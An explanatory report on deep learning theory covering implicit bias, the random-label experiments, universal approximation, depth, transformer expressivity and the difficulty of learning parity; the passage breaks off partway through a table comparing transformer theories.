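# Which function training finds among those a neural network can represent

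## What does it mean to say that training selects a function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, called the architecture, before training. Once every weight has a value, the network is one specific function, so the same input always gives the same output. Changing the weights usually gives a different function.

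In a network with a single input x, a common kind of unit called a ReLU computes max(0, ux + b), which is zero on one side of some point and a straight ramp on the other. The network multiplies each ramp by a further weight and adds the results. The sum is a line with at most one bend per unit, so a network with a million units can produce a million bends. The weights determine where the bends fall and how steep each stretch is. Researchers write this function as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights.

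Training is a procedure for setting θ. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list its ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule with a starting point. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples, for instance the average squared difference. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. From random starting weights, it works out the direction in which a small change of the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

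θ(next) = θ(now) − η · ∇L(θ(now))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using all of them. As Simon and colleagues point out, this whole process is observable, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. But millions of weights interact, so knowing the rule for each step is little help in predicting where the steps will end.

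People minimise the loss on the training examples to get a function that does well on new examples. To check whether it does, they hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those, which is called the test error. A network generalises when it does well on new examples from the same source as the training examples. An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly, and it may generalise well or terribly.

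### Many curves through the same points

Suppose the training data are three points on a graph: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the line gives 3. The curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the one with c = −1 gives −3. All of them have zero training error. A fourth point at (3, 3) would rule out every curve in this family except the line, but multiplying the added term by (x − 3) produces a new infinite family that passes through all four.

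*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) notes that for any finite dataset, any number of functions fit perfectly and disagree on inputs outside it. Any method of learning from examples therefore needs a set of candidate functions and a way of breaking ties among them. For a neural network, the candidates are all the functions its architecture can compute, and training selects one only in the sense that it breaks the ties. Gradient descent does not compare candidates. It reduces the loss step by step from its starting point and stops at one of the many functions that fit the data.

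It helps to keep three questions apart.

1. Can the architecture represent a given function at all, for some setting of its weights? This is a question about expressivity, and the universal approximation theorems address it.
2. Can a stated training procedure find that function, given limited data and time? This is learnability.
3. When many representable functions fit the data, which one does training return?

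Knowing that a network can represent a function tells us very little about whether training can find it or will choose it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, observed that a network of moderate size can represent anything a computer can calculate in moderate time, but that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can learn even small networks in the worst case. Finding and choosing can also be separated, although Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts them under one heading, "optimization and selection". For the three points above, finding a fit is trivial, and the only interesting question is which fit training produces.

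### Inductive bias, implicit bias and penalties

Inductive bias is any preference a learning set-up has for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm or an explicit term in the loss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes biases that rule out some functions from soft biases, which allow every function but favour some.

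An explicit penalty is the easiest kind to understand because someone wrote it down. Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of x. In the three-point example, the coefficients of x² and x³ are −3c and c. If we add the sum of their squares to the loss, the penalty is 10c², which is smallest at c = 0. The penalty therefore favors the straight line, although all the other curves remain in the set. Weight decay, the usual penalty for neural networks, similarly discourages large weights.

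Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm, without any penalty in the loss. For example, take a predictor with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), and starting from (2, −2), it reaches (3, −1). On the new input (1, 0), the first predictor outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. Both have zero training loss, so the step rule and the starting point determine which one training finds.

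Much of the literature calls this "implicit regularisation", which blurs a distinction. Sterkenburg and colleagues reserve "regularisation" for methods that accept a worse fit to the training data to get a simpler function, and "inductive bias" for a preference among functions that all fit perfectly. The difference affects what one can measure. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates hidden preferences by treating the final weights as if they minimised the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, which can be computed, so one can solve for the strength of the penalty. In linear regression, the method recovers the penalty on squared weights that theory predicts when training stops early. In the two-weight example, however, every step follows the loss gradient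 exactly and the last one ends where that gradient is zero, so the method would detect nothing even though the bias is clear. It seems better suited to biases that worsen the fit than to those that only select among functions that fit equally well.

### The random-label experiment

An experiment from 2016 showed that the networks of its day could reach functions in training that fit the data but did not generalise. The functions they could reach were not restricted enough to guarantee generalisation, so it mattered which function training selected.

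Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although under classical theory it should have risen, because the extra units add freedom without improving the fit. They concluded that something other than the network's size was keeping the learned function simple.

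Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, then tested the same networks on data with no relation between image and label to learn. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". They did not change the architectures or the SGD settings. The table gives their results, in per cent, without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

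| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

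The networks did no better on the test images than guessing, which would score 10%, so they had memorised the random labels and learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels. On the true labels, again without penalties or augmentation, its test accuracy was 59.80%.

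*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) informally defines effective capacity as the size of the set of functions that the training procedure can reach. If that set were small enough to guarantee good generalisation, it could not contain a fit to almost every random labelling, and training on random labels would have stalled at a high error, which it did not. Since only the labels changed between the two runs, an explanation based only on the architecture, the number of weights or the optimiser cannot account for a test accuracy of 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random ones. An adequate explanation has to include something about the data and about which fitting function the procedure reaches for those data.

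All four networks in the table are similar in size and fitted the training images perfectly when the labels were true, but the small Inception network beat the fully connected ones by more than 30 points on new images. So different architectures fitted the same data equally well but ended at functions that generalized very differently.

Explicit penalties do not make the capacity explanation work either. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

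Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d input numbers each. Their proof projects the examples onto a line, in a direction that gives each a different position, and starts one ramp just before each example. Only the first ramp affects the first example, so its slope sets that example's output. The first two ramps affect the second example, but the first slope is already fixed, so the second slope sets the output, and so on. The CIFAR-10 images, as Zhang and colleagues cropped them, have 2,352 input numbers each, so 102,352 weights would be enough to memorise the 50,000 training images. The small Inception network has about sixteen times as many weights.

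The same theorem can be applied to all 60,000 images, with true labels on the training images and wrong labels on the test images. It then shows that a network with 122,352 weights can classify every training image correctly and still get every test image wrong. Neyshabur and colleagues went further and claimed that the vast majority of perfect fits in a large network would overfit badly. Vardi (2022) takes a similar view in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Neither measured the proportion, which depends on how one counts settings of the weights.

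Researchers disagree about how much of this was new. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical model that spreads probability over smooth functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. He also points to long-standing theorems in which the guarantee for a learned function depends on the probability assigned to it in advance, not on the total number of candidates. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such guarantees are tight only when the functions that fit the data were given high probability in advance, and that this is an assumption about the data. The reply seems right, but it does not refute Wilson's historical point. Neither side thinks that the number of candidate functions explains the result.

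### Language models

A language model is a network that takes a text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights determine a function from texts to these sets of probabilities, which statisticians call conditional distributions. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Training lowers a loss called cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next.

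Language models can memorise noise too. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data and found that they could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a billion weights hold about 450 megabytes. The idea of a perfect fit applies less naturally to text than to photographs, because when the same words continue in different ways in the training text, no function can give every continuation a probability of one.

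Training can select among functions that all fit both the training and test data as well as possible. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. When given openings that never occur in such strings, like "abaa", the model still finished with equal numbers of each letter in 43.7% of cases, compared with none before training. Two other models, one with an extra training signal for this behaviour and one with a signal against it, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings. The test loss does not depend on how a model completes such openings, because they have probability zero in the data. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

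## What do universal approximation theorems guarantee?

Between 1989 and 1993, mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorems do not support the common summary that "a neural network can learn anything".

A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

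where x is the list of d input numbers, each w_j·x is a weighted sum of them, each b_j is an offset, and σ is the activation, the fixed nonlinear function that every unit applies. For ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The theorem then runs as follows. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, such as the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1, and let σ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every error ε > 0 there are a number N and a setting of the weights for which |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of K.

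*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved this on the unit cube for continuous S-shaped activations, which level off at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) extended it to any closed and bounded region and to every continuous activation that is bounded and not constant. ReLU grows without limit, so neither result covers it. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that the guarantee holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial. If σ(z) = z², for example, every unit outputs a quadratic, and the sum of any number of quadratics is still a quadratic. The units also need offsets. Without them, sums of sin(wx) are always antisymmetric around zero, so they can never approximate cos(x)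 on the interval from −1 to 1.

Someone first picks the target function and the allowed error, and the theorem then guarantees that some network approximates the target to within that error. That network may have to be enormous, and no single network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function.

### A construction with ramps

Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and produces no weights. With one input and ReLU units, though, one can write the weights down. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, mark the height of f at each cut, and join the marks with straight lines. Because f is continuous, sufficiently short pieces keep its variation within each piece below ε, and then the joined line is within ε of f everywhere. If s₁, …, s_n are the slopes of the pieces, this network draws the line:

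g(x) = f(0) + s₁·ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁)·ReLU(x − 1/n) + … + (s_n − s_{n−1})·ReLU(x − (n−1)/n)

The first unit sets off with the first slope. Each later unit switches on at one cut and adds the change in slope there.

For f(x) = x² and n = 10, the slopes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, so the first unit has weight 0.1 and the other nine have weight 0.2. On a piece running from p to q, the gap between the straight line and the parabola is (x − p)(q − x), which reaches a maximum of a quarter of the squared width at the midpoint. The maximum error is therefore 1/(4n²), or 0.0025 for ten pieces. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives the corresponding construction with units that jump from 0 to 1. It guarantees an error of at most ε with about C/ε units, where C is the steepest slope of the target. For x² at the same error, this is 800 units, so the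 kind of unit makes a large difference even when both kinds are universal.

At x = 3 the ten-unit network continues along its last slope and outputs 1 + 2 × 1.9 = 4.8, where the true value is 9. As n grows, the output at 3 approaches only 5, because the last segment approaches the tangent of the parabola at x = 1. Adding an eleventh unit, c·ReLU(x − 1), changes the output at 3 but not on the interval from 0 to 1, where the unit is zero. With c = 2.1 the network outputs 9 at x = 3, and with c = −10 it outputs −15.2. The theorem allows any value of c, since it places no condition on inputs outside K.

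### The cost in many dimensions

With two inputs, a grid of ten cells per axis has 100 cells, and with d inputs it has 10^d. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a proof for ReLU networks that uses such a grid, with the number of units proportional to the number of cells. The cropped CIFAR-10 photographs in the random-label experiment have 2,352 input numbers each, so their grid would have 10^2352 cells. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would run into it and need "astronomical numbers of terms".

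Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a class of functions that avoid this growth. A suitable function f can be written as a mixture of waves, where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and f̃(ω) its strength. Barron's condition is that

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̃(ω)| dω

is finite. It measures how much the function oscillates, with fast waves counting for more. A single wave cos(ω·x) has C_f = |ω|. Barron proved that for every n there is a network of n S-shaped units whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most (2rC_f)²/n. For a wave with |ω| = 5 on a ball of radius 1, the bound is 100/n, so 10,000 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, whether the input has three numbers or three thousand.

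The rate in Barron's bound does not depend on the dimension because his proof works by sampling. A function with finite C_f is, up to a constant, a weighted average of infinitely many units. If one draws n of these units at random and averages them, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much as a poll's accuracy depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the country. Which units are drawn depends on the target function, and Barron showed that this dependence is essential. If one chooses n functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, the worst-case squared error over the same class cannot fall faster than (1/n)^(2/d). In 20 dimensions, reducing that lower limit tenfold takes ten billion times as many functions, compared with ten times as many units for Barron's bound on networks.

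The bound has two limitations. First, it covers only average error, so the network may still be far off in small regions or, as Zhao notes, wherever inputs are very rare. Second, C_f can itself grow exponentially with d, in which case the curse of dimensionality returns. Barron lists many functions for which C_f grows only like d or its square root, and argues that functions in science and engineering are often built from these. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical assumption that the theorem does not justify.

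### What depth adds

One hidden layer is enough for universality, but for some functions it is a very wasteful way to use units. The standard example starts from a tent, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it on that interval:

τ(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Feeding the output into a second copy produces two complete tents, one as τ(x) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and another as it falls back to 0 over the second half. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so k copies produce a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) peaks and 2^k straight pieces. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs 1,048,575 units to produce the same sawtooth.

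That count is for exact copies, but Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that a shallow network of limited size can also fail to approximate a deep one. In the version that Mukherjee and Talukdar state, for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units cannot approximate it that closely.

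Few practical problems involve a function as steep as the sawtooth, however. With twenty copies, moving the input by less than a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives a function of d inputs whose steepness grows only polynomially with d. Networks with two hidden layers can represent it with a moderate number of units, while networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many.

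### Transformers and written steps

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position take in information from other positions, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a universal approximation theorem for transformers in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* Without information about word order, transformers can approximate every continuous function from sequences to sequences that treats the positions alike, so that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. If the input also encodes each token's position, they can approximate continuous functions without this restriction. The main step in the proof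 shows that attention can give a token a different internal code in each context. The small networks can then map each code to the desired output.

The usual limits apply here too. *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020), which restates the theorem, describes the inputs as fixed-size tables of numbers and starts the proof from functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. For 100 tokens of two numbers each, a grid with ten cells per axis has 10^200 cells.

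The theorem of Yun and colleagues applies to sequences of a fixed length and allows the network to be as large as needed. In practice, the network's size is fixed and texts vary in length, which limits the problems it can solve in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers however long the text is, so theorists compare it with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed size can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster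 than the logarithm of the input length.

TC0 includes multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers, but it probably excludes some problems that consist of many steps, each depending on the one before. For example, suppose five cups stand in a row and the task is to work out where each cup ends up after a long list of swaps. If TC0 is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC1, as complexity theorists generally expect, no fixed transformer can do this in one forward pass for lists of every length.

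When a model writes down intermediate results, the number of steps it can carry out in sequence grows with the amount of text written, because each new pass reads the text so far. The model can write the arrangement of the cups after the first swap, then after the second, and so on, so each pass only has to carry out one easy update. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for a class of problems that includes the cups. With polynomially many steps, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results are also about expressivity, so a trained model may still write wrong steps.

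### From existence to training

Some of the confusion about these theorems goes back to the original papers. Hornik's abstract says continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the proof only shows that suitable weights exist. Leshno and colleagues were more careful and wrote that their paper "does not concern learning". In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe universal approximation as a mathematical assurance and ChatGPT as "the definitive proof of that potential". This gives the theorem too much credit, because universality is too common a property to explain why neural networks in particular work well. Zhao points out that polynomials of unlimited degree can also approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Nobody concludes from this that a polynomial could do what ChatGPT does.

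The theorems don't cover how to find the weights, how many examples this takes, whether the result is numerically stable, or what happens outside the region K. Barron's networks are of modest size, but he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate ones in polynomial time for his class of functions. Cybenko's theorem sets no limit on the size of the weights, and very large weights can magnify tiny changes in the input. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that many simple classification problems have networks that are both accurate and stable. Yet it also shows that, for these problems, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture ends with one that is either inaccurate or unstable, in the sense that a very small change in the input can flip its answer.

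*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn functions that networks approximate well. The class consists of functions on the d-dimensional unit cube. For each function and every n, some network with n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of the function everywhere, so a large α means that small networks can be very accurate. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that, once the class allows networks of at least three layers, no algorithm that works from sampled values can guarantee a maximum error of ε with fewer than about ε^(−d) points, however large α is. This holds even when the values are exact and the target is known to belong to the class. In ten dimensions, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of ten billion examples. The bound applies to SGD, with or without weight decay.

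The difficulty arises because small networks can represent a narrow spike anywhere in the cube. If no example falls inside the spike, all the observed values are zero, whether the spike points up or down. The learner has to give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by at least the height of the spike. The number of separate places where a spike could be grows exponentially with d. This problem does not arise for the classical classes of smooth functions, roughly those that polynomials approximate well, for which there are sampling methods that achieve the full theoretical rate. The gap is thus a consequence of expressivity, since a family that can place a sharp feature anywhere with few parameters is hard to pin down from examples.

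How much this matters in practice depends on the measure of error. A narrow spike can make the maximum error large while barely changing the average. For the root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that when α is large, some method's error falls almost as fast as 1/√m in every dimension, though they do not show that the method runs efficiently. No method's error can fall faster than m^(−3/2), so a gap remains at very high accuracy. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) tightens these bounds and covers a family of error measures between the average and the maximum. It also extends the gap to neural operators, which are networks that map functions to functions.

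These are worst-case results for a learner who knows only that small networks can approximate the target well. A learner who knows more about the target can do better. If the target satisfies Barron's condition, the best-fitting network of a suitable size has a mean squared error of at most a constant times C_f·√(d·log N / N) after N examples, so the number of examples no longer has to grow exponentially with d unless C_f does. This guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting weights.

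## Which functions can a network represent but fail to learn?

Parity is the standard example of a function that a small network can represent but that gradient descent usually fails to find. The input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. If those positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three 1s there, so the answer is "odd". The training examples include the strings and their correct answers, but not which positions count.

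Write the answer as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let s be the number of 1s at the k chosen positions. A ReLU unit can work with s directly, by giving weight 1 to each chosen bit and weight 0 to all others. As s goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answer alternates between +1 and −1, so the ramp construction of the previous section only has to draw a zigzag:

g(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(s) + 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 4·ReLU(s − 2) + …

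There are k ramps, so 30 bits take 30 units. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a version with k + 1 units and no separate constant, and show that its weights are modest. They also point out that the task needs little data. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the chosen positions from a number of examples proportional to n.

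Gradient descent does far worse. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) chose the positions at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, many more than the task requires. Learning became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

### Why gradients barely help

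Let h_S be the parity of the positions in a set S, and take a different set T. The product h_S(x)·h_T(x) is itself a parity, of the positions that lie in exactly one of the two sets, because a bit in both sets counts twice and cancels. Any parity of at least one bit is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so the product averages zero, which means h_S and h_T are orthogonal. A network that has learned the parity of the wrong set is therefore right on exactly half of the inputs, no better than guessing, even if the set is wrong by a single position.

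Now suppose that the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs. Its slope with respect to one weight θ_j is

E[f(x; θ)·g_j(x)] − E[h_S(x)·g_j(x)]

where E is the average over inputs and g_j(x) is the rate at which the network's output on x changes with that weight. The first term is the same whatever the target is, so everything the gradient can reveal about S is in the second term. That term is the projection of g_j onto h_S. The 2^n parities behave like perpendicular directions of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of all these projections add up to at most the squared length of g_j:

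Σ_S (E[h_S(x)·g_j(x)])² ≤ E[g_j(x)²]

Dividing by the number of sets shows that the squared signal, averaged over the possible targets, is at most E[g_j(x)²]/2^n. Summing this bound over all the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the squared signal averages at most G²/2^n, where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For n = 30, 2^n is about a billion, so the average squared signal is at most about a billionth of G².

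The signal's length, rather than its square, is then typically at most G/32,768. If the gradient comes from m random examples, its noise is roughly G/√m, so bringing the noise down to the size of the signal takes about a billion examples per step, as many as there are strings of 30 bits. The argument holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not help. The gradient is uninformative at almost any point where training might start, so the failure is not a matter of getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

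The derivation doesn't quite prove impossibility, because it concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, and a gradient computed on one example still depends fully on that example's answer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time if the network starts from carefully constructed weights, which do not depend on the target. Shoshani and Shamir say that such results rely on contrived architectures in which training ends up carrying out Gaussian elimination. Networks aren't trained this way in practice, so the gradient argument remains a good explanation of ordinary training.

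### Parities of few bits, and one fixed parity

If the parity is known to depend on only k of the n positions, the number of candidates falls from 2^n to the number of ways to choose k positions, which grows only like n^k for any fixed k. For three positions out of 30, there are 4,060 candidates, and the same theorem's upper limit on the average squared signal is G²/4,060. A larger upper limit does not guarantee success, but in practice both ordinary networks and transformers can learn parities of two or three bits out of a moderate number of input bits.

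The bound is an average over possible targets, so it shows that every gradient method does badly on most parities, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the parity of all n bits "learns" that function perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that a suitable LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, solves the full parity. But standard networks also fail on the full parity in practice, which a theorem about the average target cannot explain.

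Shoshani and Shamir closed the gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is minus the average product of the network's output and the target, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for the exact parity. They prove that, for any fixed parity of k bits, the loss stays within exp(−k/18) of zero with high probability unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k.

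The proof concerns what a single hidden ReLU unit can learn. The unit is on for inputs on one side of a plane and off on the other, and its gradient depends on how strongly this on-off pattern correlates with the parity. The correlation can be fairly large if the unit weights the chosen bits equally and ignores the rest, but for a random weight direction the squared correlation averages less than 6·exp(−k/4). A random start almost never lands near a good direction, and from anywhere else the noisy gradient steps amount to a random walk.

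The constants are too weak to explain the failure at 30 bits, where exp(−30/18) is about 0.19, but at 300 bits the same expression is below one in ten million. The result also depends on the set-up. Shoshani and Shamir note that a network with a bump-shaped activation and whole-number starting weights can make some progress on parities under the same noisy gradient descent.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima in transformers

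Transformers can also represent parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that one layer is never enough and that four layers suffice under realistic design choices. Earlier constructions needed only two layers but used features that people avoid in practice. Yet transformers are known to be bad at learning parity, and the leading explanation uses a quantity called average sensitivity.

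The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the output. Majority outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, so a single flip changes its output only when the vote is nearly tied. This is true of a fraction of about 1/√n of inputs, and for those inputs roughly half of the bits can change the output, so the average sensitivity is roughly proportional to √n. With 101 bits it is about 8, compared with 101 for parity. A function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1.

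Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect this number to the shape of the loss around a solution. Attention averages information over positions, so flipping one bit in n typically shifts such an average by only about 1/n. For parity, that shift has to reverse the output, so the network must magnify small differences. It can do this with very large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, this division magnifies differences enormously. But a small random change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, which sharply reduces the magnification and leaves the network computing a much less sensitive function.

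Sharpness here is the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. If the outputs are ±1 and the network is wide compared with its depth, then for long inputs the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a small correction, however tiny the distance. For parity this lower bound is about 1, the same change as if every output dropped to 0. For majority it is about 1/√n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the bound places no real constraint on majority. Weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore sit in a very sharp minimum of the loss, where even a tiny random change to them can ruin the function.

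To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority and two simpler functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment. These runs also show that training can learn parity at this length even though it is hard, but Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge. Their theorem describes the loss landscape for very long inputs. It is plausible that gradient descent has trouble finding such narrow minima, but they did not prove it.

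Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the weights that make a transformer compute parity at every input length, with outputs that clear a fixed margin, have zero volume. They prove that a transformer with weights drawn at random from a bounded region has, with probability 1, many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes it.

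Kövér and colleagues conclude that such functions are "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their proof covers only weights drawn at random, not weights found by gradient descent. In the two-weight example at the start of this report, the perfect fits form a line, which has zero area in the plane, yet gradient descent goes straight to it. The theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always matters, yet transformers learn this function easily at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that their results are asymptotic. Their experiments bear more directly on learning than the zero-volume theorem does. The low sensitivity of random networks persisted after training, and networks trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities.

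### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Sensitivity is one of several theories about which tasks are hard for transformers, and most of the others are about expressivity. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven of these theories against experiments on 19 task settings. The tasks include majority and parity, looking up list items by their index, functions of a few fixed positions, binary addition, bracket matching, chains of lookups, and questions about graphs. They worked out whether each theory classifies each task as easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had none.

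They ran three kinds of experiment:

- They trained a transformer with four layers from scratch on each task, with input sizes from 8 to 256 and between 256 and 65,536 training examples. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfection 100%.
- They trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and method of encoding positions.
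- They gave five pretrained language models the tasks in plain English, with three solved examples and with reasoning switched off, so that the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

The table lists how many of each theory's predictions matched the outcomes. The last row gives a simple baseline calculated from the same outcomes.

| Theory | A task counts as easy if | Small models, same sizes (of 19) | Small models, longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
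|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | fixed memory suffices, with no periodic counting | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
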